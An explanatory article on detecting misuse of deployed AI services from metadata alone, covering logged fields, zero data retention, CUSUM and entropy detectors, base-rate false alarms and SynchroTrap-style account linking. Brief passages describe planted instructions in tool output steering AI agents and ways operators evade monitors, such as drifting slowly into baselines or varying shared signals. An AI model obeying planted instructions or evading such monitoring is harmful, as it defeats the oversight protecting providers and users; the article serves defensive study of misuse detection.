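# What aggregate statistics alone can reveal about misuse of deployed AI

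## What can be known about AI use without reading it?

Content-blind oversight means looking for misuse of an AI service without having a person or a machine read the content, which is what users send to the model and what the model returns. It uses metadata, the other facts a provider records about a request, such as its time, its length and the account behind it. Telephone companies have long used records of who called whom and for how long to bill customers, and sometimes to spot fraud, without listening to the calls.

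AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic forbid some uses of their models, including committing fraud, writing malware and getting help with weapons. The direct way to enforce these rules is to examine conversations, which both companies do with automated systems. But customers put patient records, contracts and unreleased source code into their prompts, and some don't want the provider to store any of it. If a provider can't examine conversations, how much misuse it can find depends first on what else it records.

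### The record of a single request

Suppose a shop has built a customer-service assistant on a provider's AI model, and a shopper types in a question. The shop's server sends the question to the provider's application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. It also sends an API key, a secret string that identifies the shop as the paying customer. The provider's servers check the key and record the time, the sender's network (IP) address and the user agent, a short line of text that identifies the client software. They pass the question to the model the shop has chosen and count the tokens, the word fragments that models read and write and that providers charge for. If the call fails, they log an error. The provider bills the shop, which pays by card or bank transfer.

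| Field | What it holds | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Name, email address, phone number, organisation | Which requests have one owner |
| API key | An identifier for the key | Which program or team sent a request |
| Time | Date and time of each request | Bursts, fixed schedules, activity at unusual hours |
| Network address | IP address, internet provider, approximate location | Accounts that share a connection; a login from a new country |
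| Client software | User agent, operating system, device identifier | A script where one would expect a person |
| Model and settings | Model name, service tier, processing region | A sudden move to one model |
| Token counts | Tokens in, tokens out, tokens read from a cache | The size and shape of a task |
| Tool use | Number of web searches and code sessions | An automated agent at work rather than a chat |
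| Errors | Time of the failure, feature in use | Repeated failed attempts |
| Payment | Billing details, transaction history | Accounts with one payer |

Most of these fields appear in the providers' own documents. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) covers the IP address, browser, device identifiers, time zone, country, payment details and transaction history. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* adds the internet provider and, when an error occurs, the time of the error and the feature in use. Both policies mainly concern people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly. For businesses that call the API, the usage reports offered to customers are a better guide, since a provider presumably holds at least the data it reports. OpenAI's *Usage* returns requests, tokens and cost for each time interval, and Anthropic's *Get Messages Usage Report* allows intervals as short as a minute.

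This record does not identify individual shoppers. The provider sees one key, one server address and one payer, however many people type into the assistant. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that customers attach a "safety identifier" to each request. This is a hash of the user's name or email address, a scrambled string that stays the same for each user without revealing their name. OpenAI does not require it, and without it the metadata of one abusive shopper is mixed in with that of thousands of ordinary ones.

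Resale splits usage records further. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude alongside other models, Amazon is the data processor rather than Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. An operator who uses Claude both through Bedrock and directly from Anthropic may therefore leave part of the trail with each company. Metadata and content can also overlap. For example, Anthropic says an error log may include whatever content the user provided when the error occurred.

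### Four levels of access

How much detail an overseer keeps in this data matters more for detecting misuse than the number of fields.

**Totals over everyone** are the least detailed level. They are counts, rates or distributions with no account attached. A sample in OpenAI's *How to use the Usage API and Cost API* covers about six and a half hours in one organisation. It shows 470 requests, 141,201 input tokens and 9,756 output tokens, with the fields for user, project and key left empty. Each request averaged roughly 300 tokens in and 21 out, so the task probably called for short answers, such as sorting messages into categories. The sample doesn't show whether the requests came from one person or 470. A total for a whole service has the same form but covers far more people.

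**Metadata per account or group** are the same figures split up. In both companies' usage reports, a customer can use the "group by" instruction to split a total into a separate row for each user or key. Anthropic gives an example row in which one user, with one key, on one day in August 2025, sent 1,500 uncached input tokens, reused 200 from a cache, received 500 output tokens and triggered ten web searches. The provider can also create groups that no customer has declared, such as all accounts that pay with the same card.

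**Derived signals** are labels or scores that a machine computes from content and passes on without the content. A classifier might mark a conversation "possible malware, high severity", and an analyst would see only those words. Oversight that uses derived signals is not content-blind, because a machine has read the conversation even if no person ever does. The word "metadata" can obscure this, as when OpenAI describes classifier outputs as "metadata derived from that customer content".

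**Stored content** is the fullest level. The provider keeps prompts and responses so that machines or people can review them later. OpenAI keeps them by default for up to 30 days in abuse monitoring logs, which also hold classifier outputs. Google may log prompts for abuse monitoring and keep them for up to 90 days, and authorised employees may assess flagged ones, under the terms in Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*.

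"Aggregate" refers to how many cases a number covers, and "metadata" to the kind of fact behind it, though people often use the two words interchangeably. The share of all conversations that concern chemistry is an aggregate, but a person or program has to read the conversations to compute it. The IP address of a single request is metadata but not an aggregate. A company that says it watches "only aggregate metadata" could therefore mean one worldwide total or a minute-by-minute history of every customer.

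Most successful detection uses metadata about individual accounts or groups of accounts, and totals across all users contribute little. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distillation campaigns, which involved mass querying of Claude, against its terms, to train their own models on the answers. The campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, an average of fewer than 700 per account. Anthropic linked the accounts and traced them to their operators through correlated IP addresses and other request metadata. In DeepSeek's case, it also saw shared payment methods and synchronised timing. A service-wide total would include none of these details. Anthropic also relied on the structure and subject of the prompts and did not say how many accounts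 metadata alone would have exposed, so the case is only partial evidence that misuse can be detected without reading content.

### Zero data retention, and models that report nothing

Some customers can have the fullest level switched off through zero data retention (ZDR), a provider's promise not to store prompts and responses after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds that staff cannot review the content. The model still has to read a prompt to answer it, and a classifier can read it while the request is being processed.

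Zero data retention (ZDR) removes stored content but can leave the three less detailed levels of data in place. At OpenAI, ZDR restricts only customer content, not "system data", which includes account data, usage statistics and billing information. Under its own version of ZDR, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers. It may also keep usage statistics from Claude Code, its programming tool, if the customer has turned on metrics logging.

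Even under zero data retention (ZDR), providers may store content in exceptional cases. Anthropic may keep inputs and outputs for up to two years when its automated systems flag a session. OpenAI retains images that a classifier marks as possible child sexual abuse material. It also reserves the right, after written notice, to withdraw ZDR from a customer for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, ZDR may be impossible with some advanced features. In 2026, providers took different positions on ZDR for the most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required 30 days of storage from June, while OpenAI committed in August to keep offering ZDR.

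Usage records allow oversight only of hosted models. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download and run on their own hardware. Running the model this way requires no account, key or contact with the developer, who then has nothing to examine at any of the four levels. A company that hosts such a model for others will have metadata about its own customers, and a program built around the model could be made to report back, but the weights alone don't collect or send any data.

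### What an overseer looks for

In a coordinated campaign, one operator runs many accounts for a single purpose, such as distillation, spam or propaganda. Each account may look ordinary on its own, so the evidence is in what the accounts share, for example a payment card, a block of network addresses, or a habit of starting and stopping together. The operator can vary these to avoid detection, and a network is even harder to pick out if it also carries traffic from unrelated, honest customers.

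A compromised source is a legitimate one that an attacker has taken over or tampered with, such as an account whose password has leaked, or an API key that a programmer left in public code and a stranger now uses at the owner's expense. Comparing an account's current activity with its past activity can help reveal the takeover. OpenAI estimates a user's location from the IP address partly to notice unusual logins, according to its privacy policy. Anthropic gives business customers a feed of account events that records the user's email address, IP address and user agent. The feed includes logins and settings changes but not exchanges with the model, according to Anthropic's *Audit della Piattaforma Claude per la conformità API*, so it can help to show that someone has entered an account but not what they asked Claude to do there.

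The compromised source can also be a tool or web page read by an AI agent, which is a model that carries out tasks by calling other software. An attacker can plant instructions in the text that the tool or page returns. This is much harder to detect without reading the text, because the account, key, address and payer are all legitimate. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.64 for detection on such traffic from metadata alone, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

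For misuse that nobody has yet described, the overseer has no past examples to train a detector on and no rule to check against. The overseer can only watch the baseline, the level or pattern of use expected if nothing unusual were happening, and hope that the new misuse disturbs it. Many innocent events also disturb it, such as the release of a new model, a customer's successful product launch, or the start of a school term. A departure from the baseline can show an investigator where to look, but someone then has to find the cause by other means.

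None of these problems is unique to AI. Operators of encrypted messaging services have looked for spam rings and stolen accounts under much the same restriction for years.

### Collecting, finding and releasing

Telemetry, anomaly detection and differential privacy do different jobs, and one system can use all of them, although discussions of privacy and oversight often present them as competing options.

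Telemetry is the usage data that a service automatically gathers about its own operation, including most of the fields in the table above. Privacy-preserving forms of telemetry limit what the service gathers or who can connect a figure to a person.

An anomaly detection program calculates a baseline from past data, measures how far new activity is from it, and raises an alert when the distance passes a threshold. If an API key has sent about 200 requests a day for a year and then sends 40,000 on a Sunday, almost any such program will raise an alert. If it sends 400, the result depends on where the engineers set the threshold. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also flags more innocent customers. Anomaly detection can use metadata or content, so overseers who rely on it may differ in how much they read.

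Differential privacy guarantees a limit on how much any one person's data can change a published result. In its standard form, adding or removing one person's data may change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε (epsilon) is a number the publisher chooses. With ε at 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, and the output reveals almost nothing about whether a given person is in the data. With ε at 1, the factor is about 2.7. Publishers usually meet the limit by adding random noise to their figures, and a smaller epsilon needs more noise. Differential privacy does not detect misuse, and because it covers only published results, the company can still keep exact records.

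A provider could use telemetry to count each account's requests, run an anomaly detector on those counts internally, and pass suspicious accounts to an investigator. Once a month, it could add noise to its service-wide totals and send them to a regulator. The regulator could then see that traffic had doubled, but could not trace the increase to any account.

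## How does network anomaly detection find an attack without reading the traffic, and how often is it wrong?

Network operators were searching activity records for attacks long before AI companies were monitoring accounts. Much of the method goes back to *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, a 1987 paper by the computer scientist Dorothy Denning. Denning hypothesized that anyone who breaks into a computer or misuses it will use it abnormally. A program with a record of each user's normal behaviour could then flag an intruder without a description of the attack.

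In Denning's model, the computer writes an audit record for every action, listing the user, the action, the file or program involved, any error, the resources used and the time. A program uses these records to build a profile of each user, such as the usual number of logins a day or the processor time per session, and raises an alarm when new activity differs too much from the profile. Denning left open how well anyone could separate intrusions from the many other causes of unusual behaviour, and separating them is still the main difficulty.

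On a network, the closest equivalent of an audit record is a flow record. Data crosses the internet in small blocks called packets. Each packet has a header containing the addresses of the sender and receiver, and port numbers that identify the program at each end. Routers can summarise all the packets of one exchange in a single flow record, which lists the addresses, ports, times, and number of packets and bytes, but not what the packets contained.

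### A limit on a count

The simplest detector compares a count with a fixed limit. One of Denning's examples was more than ten failed passwords in a short period, which suggests that someone is guessing.

The limit can also come from a user's own past. Suppose a customer's API key averages 100 requests a day with a standard deviation of 10, and the daily counts follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. About two-thirds of days will then fall between 90 and 110. A common rule raises an alarm when a day's count is more than three standard deviations from the average, which here means below 70 or above 130. Chance alone will trigger this rule on 0.27% of days, or about once a year.

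Usage of an AI model is often less regular than that. A school's requests stop in the holidays, and a company may run one huge job each quarter. For irregular data, Denning pointed to Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution but gives a much weaker guarantee. Under it, at most one day in nine can be more than three standard deviations from the average. The textbook false-alarm rate may therefore be far too low, so an overseer has to measure how often a rule misfires on real customers.

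Even at the textbook false-alarm rate of 0.27%, a provider that applied the three-sigma rule to a million keys would get about 2,700 false alarms every day.

The rule is also slow to detect small, lasting changes. If a thief begins to use the key lightly and the average daily count rises from 100 to 110, the chance that any one day exceeds 130 is only about 2.3%, so the average wait for an alarm is 44 days. The wait is long because the rule checks each day's count without combining it with earlier days.

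### Adding up small departures

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of small departures from the baseline. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 as a way to monitor factory production.

A program first converts each day's count into a number of standard deviations above or below the baseline, z. A count of 110 gives a z of 1, and a count of 95 gives −0.5. The program then updates the running total C:

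C(today) = max(0, C(yesterday) + z(today) − k)

The program raises an alarm when the total, C, exceeds a limit, h. Every day it subtracts a small allowance, k, so that ordinary fluctuations don't accumulate. It also keeps the total from falling below zero, because a negative total built up over a long quiet spell could hide a later rise. A second total, with the sign of z reversed, detects falls in the same way.

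With the usual settings, k is 0.5 and h is 5. While nothing has changed, z averages zero, so the allowance keeps pulling the total back towards zero. After the thief's arrival, z averages 1 and the total grows by about half a point a day. It therefore takes about ten days to reach 5, as in this invented example:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
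| Requests | 108 | 115 | 104 | 112 | 109 | 118 | 107 | 111 | 106 | 113 |
| Running total | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.3 |

The alarm comes on day ten, although no single day came near 130.

*Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, a guide from the statistical software maker JMP, compares the average waits under the two rules. The table below applies its figures to the same key.

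| Lasting rise in daily requests | Three-sigma rule: average days to alarm | CUSUM: average days to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 2.5 | 281 | 139 |
| 5 | 155 | 38 |
| 10 | 44 | 10 |
| 20 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 30 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

CUSUM detects a rise of 10 requests a day about four times as fast as the three-sigma rule, and it gives fewer false alarms. The three-sigma rule is faster once the rise passes about 25 requests a day. An overseer could run both and accept more false alarms.

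According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, the best value of k is half the size of the shift the overseer wants to detect, measured in standard deviations. With that value, no other rule with equally few false alarms will detect that shift sooner. A smaller k is better for smaller shifts but slower to detect large ones. An overseer looking for unknown misuse doesn't know the size of the shift in advance, so this formula is only a partial guide.

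CUSUM does not solve the problem of scale either. At one false alarm per key every 465 days, a million keys would still produce more than 2,000 false alarms a day. The calculation also assumes that daily fluctuations are independent of each other, so an overseer would first have to remove the effects of weekly cycles and holidays from the data.

### When the total stays the same

An attack can change who sends the traffic without changing how much there is. Suppose 1,000 requests arrive in an hour from 1,000 different addresses, and in the next hour another 1,000 arrive, 500 of them from one address. The count is the same, so neither a threshold nor CUSUM would detect the change.

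Entropy measures how evenly a total is spread. If address i sends nᵢ of the S requests, the entropy in bits is:

H = −Σ (nᵢ/S) log₂(nᵢ/S)

Entropy is zero when every request comes from one address, and it is highest, at log₂ N, when N addresses send equal numbers. In the first hour it is log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits. In the second hour, the busy address sends half the requests and contributes 0.5 bits. The other 500 addresses contribute about 0.01 bits each, or 4.98 together. Entropy has therefore fallen to 5.48 bits, a large drop that a program can treat like any other unusual number.

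*Mining Anomalies Using Traffic Feature Distributions* (Lakhina, Crovella and Diot, 2005) tested this idea on two large research networks. Abilene connected more than 200 American universities, and Géant linked research networks across Europe. The researchers had three weeks of flow data from each network, sampled at one packet in 100 on Abilene and one in 1,000 on Géant. They used four header fields: source address, destination address, source port and destination port.

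Different attacks change these fields in different ways. In a port scan, an attacker tries many ports on a few machines in search of a way in, so the destination ports become more dispersed and the destination addresses more concentrated. During one scan on Abilene, the most common destination address appeared more than 500 times in a five-minute sample, compared with about 30 times normally. The number of bytes and packets barely changed.

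The detector worked in four steps:

1. For each pair of entry and exit points on the network, a program computed the entropy of the four fields every five minutes. Abilene had 121 such pairs, which gave 484 numbers per interval.
2. Principal component analysis, a method for finding variables that rise and fall together, picked out the ten strongest patterns in these numbers. They accounted for about 85% of the variation and served as the baseline.
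3. The program subtracted the baseline from each interval and measured the size of what was left.
4. If the remainder was too large, the program raised an alarm and identified the pairs of locations responsible.

Because the third step combines all 484 numbers, several changes that are each too small to notice can together trigger an alarm.

On Abilene, entropy and volume measures together produced 444 detections. Of these, 152 came from volume alone, 258 from entropy alone, and only 34 from both. The overlap was also small on Géant, with 464 detections from volume alone, 461 from entropy alone, and 86 from both. On Abilene, the volume measures missed every port scan and every network scan, in which an attacker tries the same port on many machines.

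These figures do not show how many attacks both methods missed. To measure that, Lakhina and colleagues inserted recorded traffic from three attacks into the Abilene data at various strengths. Two were denial-of-service attacks, which flood a machine to make it unusable, and the third was a worm, a program that spreads by scanning for vulnerable machines. Even when the worm made up 0.63% of the average traffic between two points, the detector with entropy caught it about 80% of the time. Volume measures were ineffective at that level.

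The data did not need to be very precise. Abilene had blanked the last 11 bits of every address, which merges up to 2,048 neighbouring addresses into one. When the researchers did the same to a week of Géant data, detections fell only from 132 to 128. This suggests that an overseer can coarsen some kinds of metadata without losing many detections. Coarsening is a different approach from adding noise to satisfy differential privacy.

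An AI provider could compute the entropy of requests across accounts, networks or payment cards, which would give a single aggregate number without identifying anyone. But to act on a sudden drop, the provider would need to find the account behind it, so it would have to keep more detailed records for at least a while. An attacker could also try to imitate the usual distribution of requests. Lakhina and colleagues thought this would be hard on a network, but an operator with thousands of ordinary-looking accounts already partly does it, and an overseer may have to link the accounts instead.

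### What the alarms were

Lakhina and colleagues inspected all 444 Abilene detections by hand, using the flow records and, for outages, the network's own operations reports.

| Cause | Detections |
|---|---|
| Very large transfer between two machines | 221 |
| Unknown | 64 |
| False alarm | 43 |
| Port scan | 30 |
| Network scan | 28 |
| Denial-of-service attack | 27 |
| Equipment outage | 15 |
| Sudden crowd of ordinary visitors | 9 |
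| One machine sending to many | 7 |

The researchers put the false alarm rate at about 10%, since 43 of the 444 detections showed nothing unusual on inspection. But they counted any real anomaly as a success, even if it was harmless. Most of the large transfers, for example, were routine speed tests by a physics laboratory. Scans and denial-of-service attacks made up only 85 of the 444 detections, or about 19%. Someone looking only for misuse would have found roughly four out of five alarms irrelevant, although a few of the unknown cases later turned out to be port scans.

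This result was reasonable for network engineers, who want to hear about outages and unusual loads as well as attacks. *Mining Anomalies in Network-Wide Flow Data* (Lakhina, Crovella and Diot, 2006) presented the method to them as a way to find "both operational & malicious incidents". An AI company's abuse team looks only for misuse, so an alarm about a customer's successful product launch is of no use to it.

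The 43 false alarms averaged about two a day and affected fewer than 1% of the roughly 6,000 five-minute intervals in the three weeks. A small team can handle that. But the method makes only one decision per interval for the whole network, and anomalies on Abilene were fairly common. A provider that tests every account separately makes millions of decisions, and very few of the accounts are likely to be malicious.

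### Why a rare offence produces mostly false alarms

Suppose a provider has 100 million accounts, of which 1 in 10,000 is malicious. Its detector catches 90% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones.

The detector flags 9,000 of the 10,000 malicious accounts and 1% of the 99,990,000 innocent ones, which is 999,900. Fewer than 1% of the roughly one million alarms are correct. At ten minutes per alarm, reviewing them all would take about 168,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 100 people.

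A better detection rate hardly helps. If the detector caught every malicious account, the correct share would rise only from 0.89% to 0.99%. The false positive rate makes nearly all the difference:

| False positive rate | Malicious accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | 999,900 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 9,000 | 99,990 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 9,000 | 9,999 | 47% |
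| 0.001% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% |

At a false positive rate of 0.01%, about 47% of alarms are correct, and the backlog shrinks to about 3,200 hours, or a year's work for two people. But the table assumes the detector still catches 90% of malicious accounts, and a provider usually can't achieve both rates just by raising the alarm threshold, because a higher threshold also misses more misuse. If the detector's scores for innocent and malicious accounts form two bell curves of equal width, lowering the false positive rate from 1% to 0.01% cuts the share of malicious accounts it catches from 90% to about 46%. Only about three in ten alarms would then be correct. To reach the table's 47%, the provider would need a better detector or better data.

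*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied base-rate reasoning to computer security. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the accuracy of the test and ignore how rare the offence is. Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen computers, 100,000 events a day and two intrusions, each affecting one event. If the detector has a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms are correct even if it detects both intrusions. With a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 and a detection rate of 70%, about 58% are correct. Axelsson concluded that a useful detector at such a site would need a false positive rate below 1 in 100,000.

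In the few published tests of anomaly detectors, false positive rates were at least ten times this target, and several detectors in the wider comparison had rates up to a thousand times too high. Signature detection systems, which look for the marks of known attacks, sometimes came close to the target, but their detection rates fell sharply when testers used attacks that the systems' designers had not seen.

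Axelsson also considered how many false alarms people will tolerate. There were no experiments on intrusion detection staff, so he used studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most operators would stop trusting a device well before half its alarms were false. That may be too pessimistic for a large abuse team that reviews alarms full time, but it is easy to believe of a single administrator with other duties. Security specialists have also long known that an intruder does best to try to get past an alarm during working hours, because guards who are used to false alarms are less likely to react.

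Axelsson acknowledged that his figures for the site are assumptions, and the figures for the 100 million accounts are too. The base rate of misuse on AI services could be higher than 1 in 10,000, especially for minor offences such as spam. It could be much lower for serious offences such as seeking help with a biological weapon, and then almost every alarm would be false even at a false-alarm rate of 0.001%.

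### Why learned detectors stayed in the laboratory

A machine learning program could learn a far more detailed picture of normal use than an average and a standard deviation. But in 2010, after years of academic work, few systems of this kind were in operational use. Most operators still relied on signatures, while machine learning was doing well at spam filtering and product recommendations. The network security researchers Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why in *Outside the Closed World*, published that year.

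"Outside the Closed World" argues in part that learning programs are better at recognising things that resemble past examples than at recognising something new. A spam filter trains on many examples of both spam and ordinary mail. An anomaly detector usually trains on ordinary traffic alone and treats everything else as suspect. This works only if the training data include every kind of ordinary traffic, which is the "closed world" of the title. On a real network, people keep using the network in new and harmless ways, which the detector flags as suspect.

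Mistakes also do more harm in security. A shopper can ignore a poor book recommendation, but a false alarm uses up an analyst's time, and a missed attack can do serious damage.

Sommer and Paxson described a "semantic gap" between what a detector reports and what an operator needs to know. The detector reports that some activity is unusual, and the operator has to find out what it is and whether it breaks the organization's rules. A university may allow file sharing that a bank forbids. The gap is at least as wide for AI services. Token counts could be identical for a customer who sends 50,000 short, similar requests overnight to sort reviews into categories, which is permitted, and one who does so to collect answers for training a rival model, which is not.

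Traffic also varies much more than newcomers expect, even on a healthy network. It tends to be steadier over hours or days than over seconds, which is a reason to use aggregate statistics. But a detector that waits for a daily total can't react to an attack until the day ends.

The last problem they raised was evaluation. Companies rarely share real traffic, so for years researchers depended on a few public datasets, including simulated traffic from tests for DARPA, the US military's research agency. Axelsson had already suspected that those tests made detectors look better than they were, because the attacks changed between training and testing while the ordinary traffic did not. A detector that accepted only a very narrow range of traffic as normal would have scored well in the tests but raised constant false alarms in real use. An attacker can also increase misuse slowly enough that the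 detector comes to classify it as normal, which is a danger for any provider that recalculates its baselines from recent data.

### Fewer and better alarms

Sommer and Paxson recommended that a machine-learning detector look for one well-defined kind of attack, so that its designers know which features matter and how much harm a mistake would do. A narrow target can also raise the base rate. Suppose 1 in 100 new accounts with prepaid cards is malicious, and there are a million such accounts. The detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would flag 9,000 malicious accounts and 9,900 innocent ones. Nearly half the alarms would be correct, even though the detector itself is no better. However, the overseer would be ignoring everyone outside the group, and a careful attacker would soon pay by bank transfer.

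Recent work on detecting specific kinds of attack has had mixed results. *AI-Assisted Signal Extraction and Misuse Detection in Internet Systems*, a dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, looks for impostors on SSH, an encrypted system for controlling a computer remotely. It reports that the timing and length of packets alone can support effective detection under realistic operating conditions. This is a favourable case, because encryption doesn't remove the rhythm of a person's typing. Attacks through an AI agent's tools appear harder to detect. The 2026 study of tool-call traffic reported an AUROC of 0.64. If we again assume two bell curves of equal width, a detector with that score that flagged 1% of innocent cases would catch only about 3% of attacks. These two cases suggest that success depends heavily on whether the misuse leaves a physical or statistical trace of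 its own. They don't show that general-purpose anomaly detection has overcome the problems it had in 2010.

Another remedy is to wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every signal is costly because of false alarms, while ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" as a middle course. In the example of 100 million accounts, a malicious account is 90 times as likely as an innocent one to trigger the detector, so each alarm multiplies the odds that an account is malicious by 90. The probability that it is malicious is 0.9% after one alarm, about 45% after a second, and nearly 99% after a third.

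This holds only if the alarms are independent, and they often aren't. A business that runs its jobs at 3 a.m. will look odd every night for the same innocent reason, and a hundred alarms about it would be little more evidence of an attack than one. Waiting also gives a real attacker more time.

An overseer could instead require two different detectors to agree. On Abilene, this would have removed most of the speed tests, outages and false alarms, but it would have kept only 34 of the 444 detections and lost every port and network scan. Detectors that measure different things are most useful when they find different attacks, and requiring agreement discards any attack that only one of them finds.

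Grouping alarms reduces the analyst's work and does less harm than raising a threshold. If 300 flagged accounts share one payment card, an analyst can treat them as a single case, and the shared card is also evidence. Grouping doesn't help with an offender who uses only one account.

A person usually has to inspect the alarms that remain. On Abilene, the researchers could explain most of them without reading the packets' contents, and 64 of the 444 (14%) were still unknown after the first inspection. Port numbers helped a lot. Some of the network scans, for example, were aimed at port 1433, which pointed to a worm that attacks Microsoft's database software. An AI request has no equivalent of a port number. The record includes the model used and the number of tokens processed, but homework, marketing copy and malware can all go to the same model at the same length. An analyst who can't open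 the conversation will often have to ask the customer what the account is for, or leave the alarm unresolved.

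## Can metadata expose a coordinated campaign?

In July 2026, ChatGPT users sent prompts designed to extract the model's hidden reasoning, the working that OpenAI leaves out of the final answer. OpenAI described this as consistent with distillation. On 24 and 25 July, it saw 16,000 such prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, an article on the security news site CyberScoop.

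Four prompts from one account would not attract attention, and the campaign is no easier to see in the total. ChatGPT handled roughly 2.5 billion messages a day in 2025. If the average stayed at that level and messages arrived independently, the daily count would follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the average, here 50,000. The campaign added about 8,000 messages a day, or 0.16 standard deviations. In a group of users who together normally send 10,000 messages a day, the standard deviation would be only 100, so the same 8,000 messages would raise the count by 80 standard deviations.

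Real traffic is far less steady than this, so the last column of the table assumes that daily traffic typically varies by 5%.

| Traffic under observation | Messages a day | Campaign in standard deviations, Poisson noise | Campaign in standard deviations, 5% variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 2.5 billion | 0.16 | 0.00006 |
| A large group | 1 million | 8 | 0.16 |
| A small group | 10,000 | 80 | 16 |

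The comparison is only illustrative, because the total is a year old, the 5% is an assumption, and the campaign's users did not all belong to one group. A more recent total would probably make the campaign even harder to see. ChatGPT was growing by about 10% a month in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. If messages grew at that rate, the daily total would rise by about 8 million each day, a thousand times what the campaign added. Entropy would not help either, because it changes noticeably only when a few senders account for a large share of the traffic, and this campaign's share was about 0.0003%.

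Dividing the traffic into small groups helps expose a campaign only if its prompts fall into the same group. If OpenAI divided its users at random into 250,000 groups that each sent 10,000 messages a day, each group would receive an average of 0.03 campaign prompts. Users have to be grouped by something that the operator's accounts share.

### What ties accounts together

*Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) suggests that accounts run by the same operator resemble each other partly for economic reasons. An operator has a limited number of machines and pays for the time they run, so many accounts work from the same few addresses. The operator may also have promised a customer a number of "likes" by a set date, so the accounts work at the same time.

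An AI provider can look for several such links, and all of them also occur among innocent customers.

Accounts that share a network address may belong to one owner or to strangers behind one connection. In one day of Facebook logins, most addresses had fewer than 100 users, but a few had more than 100,000.

A shared payment method is usually stronger evidence of coordination, since few people pay for 50 accounts, but an employer or a school district may pay for thousands.

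Close sign-up times can reveal accounts that someone created in bulk, but they can also occur when a teacher asks a class to register at the start of a lesson.

**Synchronised activity** means accounts start, pause and stop together, or all move to a new model on the same day. Avoiding this pattern slows an operator down. But honest businesses also schedule automated jobs, many of which start at midnight or on the hour, so their accounts can look synchronised too.

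Several links between accounts are much better evidence of a campaign than one, provided the links don't have the same innocent cause. The accounts of a class of 30 pupils could share an address, a payer, a sign-up time and a timetable. To tell the class from a campaign, a provider might check whether the accounts are also active at three in the morning.

### How SynchroTrap found two million accounts

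The best published evidence on linking accounts comes from Facebook, which used a program called SynchroTrap on its own site and on Instagram. Cao and colleagues at Duke University built it with Facebook engineers. One group of 450 accounts uploaded spam photos advertising diet pills. Over a week, they shared a handful of IP addresses and uploaded in bursts, while 450 ordinary accounts uploaded at scattered times from many addresses.

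SynchroTrap looks for this pattern without examining the photos:

1. It sorts actions by type, such as logins, photo uploads and "likes". An operator often misuses only one feature, and unrelated activity would hide the pattern.
2. It reduces each action to a user, a time and a "constraint", which is something the operator can't cheaply vary. For logins and photo uploads, the constraint is the network address. For likes, follows and app installations, it is the page, person or app that benefits.
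3. It counts two users' actions as a match if they have the same constraint and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour.
4. It compares pairs of users over a longer period, such as a week. If one user took A actions, the other took B, and M of them match, their similarity is M / (A + B − M). This measure, the Jaccard similarity, runs from 0 to 1.
5. It links every pair whose similarity is above a threshold. Accounts joined by a chain of links form a cluster.
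6. It discards clusters of fewer than about 200 accounts. Facebook's security team had found that almost every account in larger clusters was malicious.

Suppose two accounts each log in 20 times in a week from one address, and 16 of the logins match. Their similarity is 16/24, or 0.67. Suppose also that two colleagues share an office address, and each logs in during 20 of the week's 40 working hours, chosen at random. If logins match only when they fall in the same hour, the colleagues will have about ten matches and a similarity of about 10/30, or 0.33. A threshold of 0.5 would link only the first pair, but a threshold of 0.3 would also link the colleagues. Facebook kept its thresholds secret.

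In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns with more than two million accounts. Facebook's security staff then inspected random samples of those accounts.

| Action | Constraint | Campaigns | Accounts | Share of sample confirmed malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking a page | Page | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% |
| Following on Instagram | Person followed | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% |
| Logging in | Network address | 321 | 564,000 | 100% |
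| Installing an app | App | 74 | 164,000 | 100% |
| Uploading a photo | Network address | 29 | 120,000 | 100% |

These rates are remarkable for a site with more than 600 million daily users, where abuse is rare enough that most alarms would normally be false. SynchroTrap avoids this problem by evaluating groups of accounts rather than individual ones. Many innocent people behave oddly on a site that large, but 200 strangers are very unlikely to be active at the same odd hours from the same addresses for a week.

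Facebook's other systems had missed about 88% of the accounts found by linking. Many of those systems looked for abrupt changes in activity, which is roughly what a threshold on each account's requests would do.

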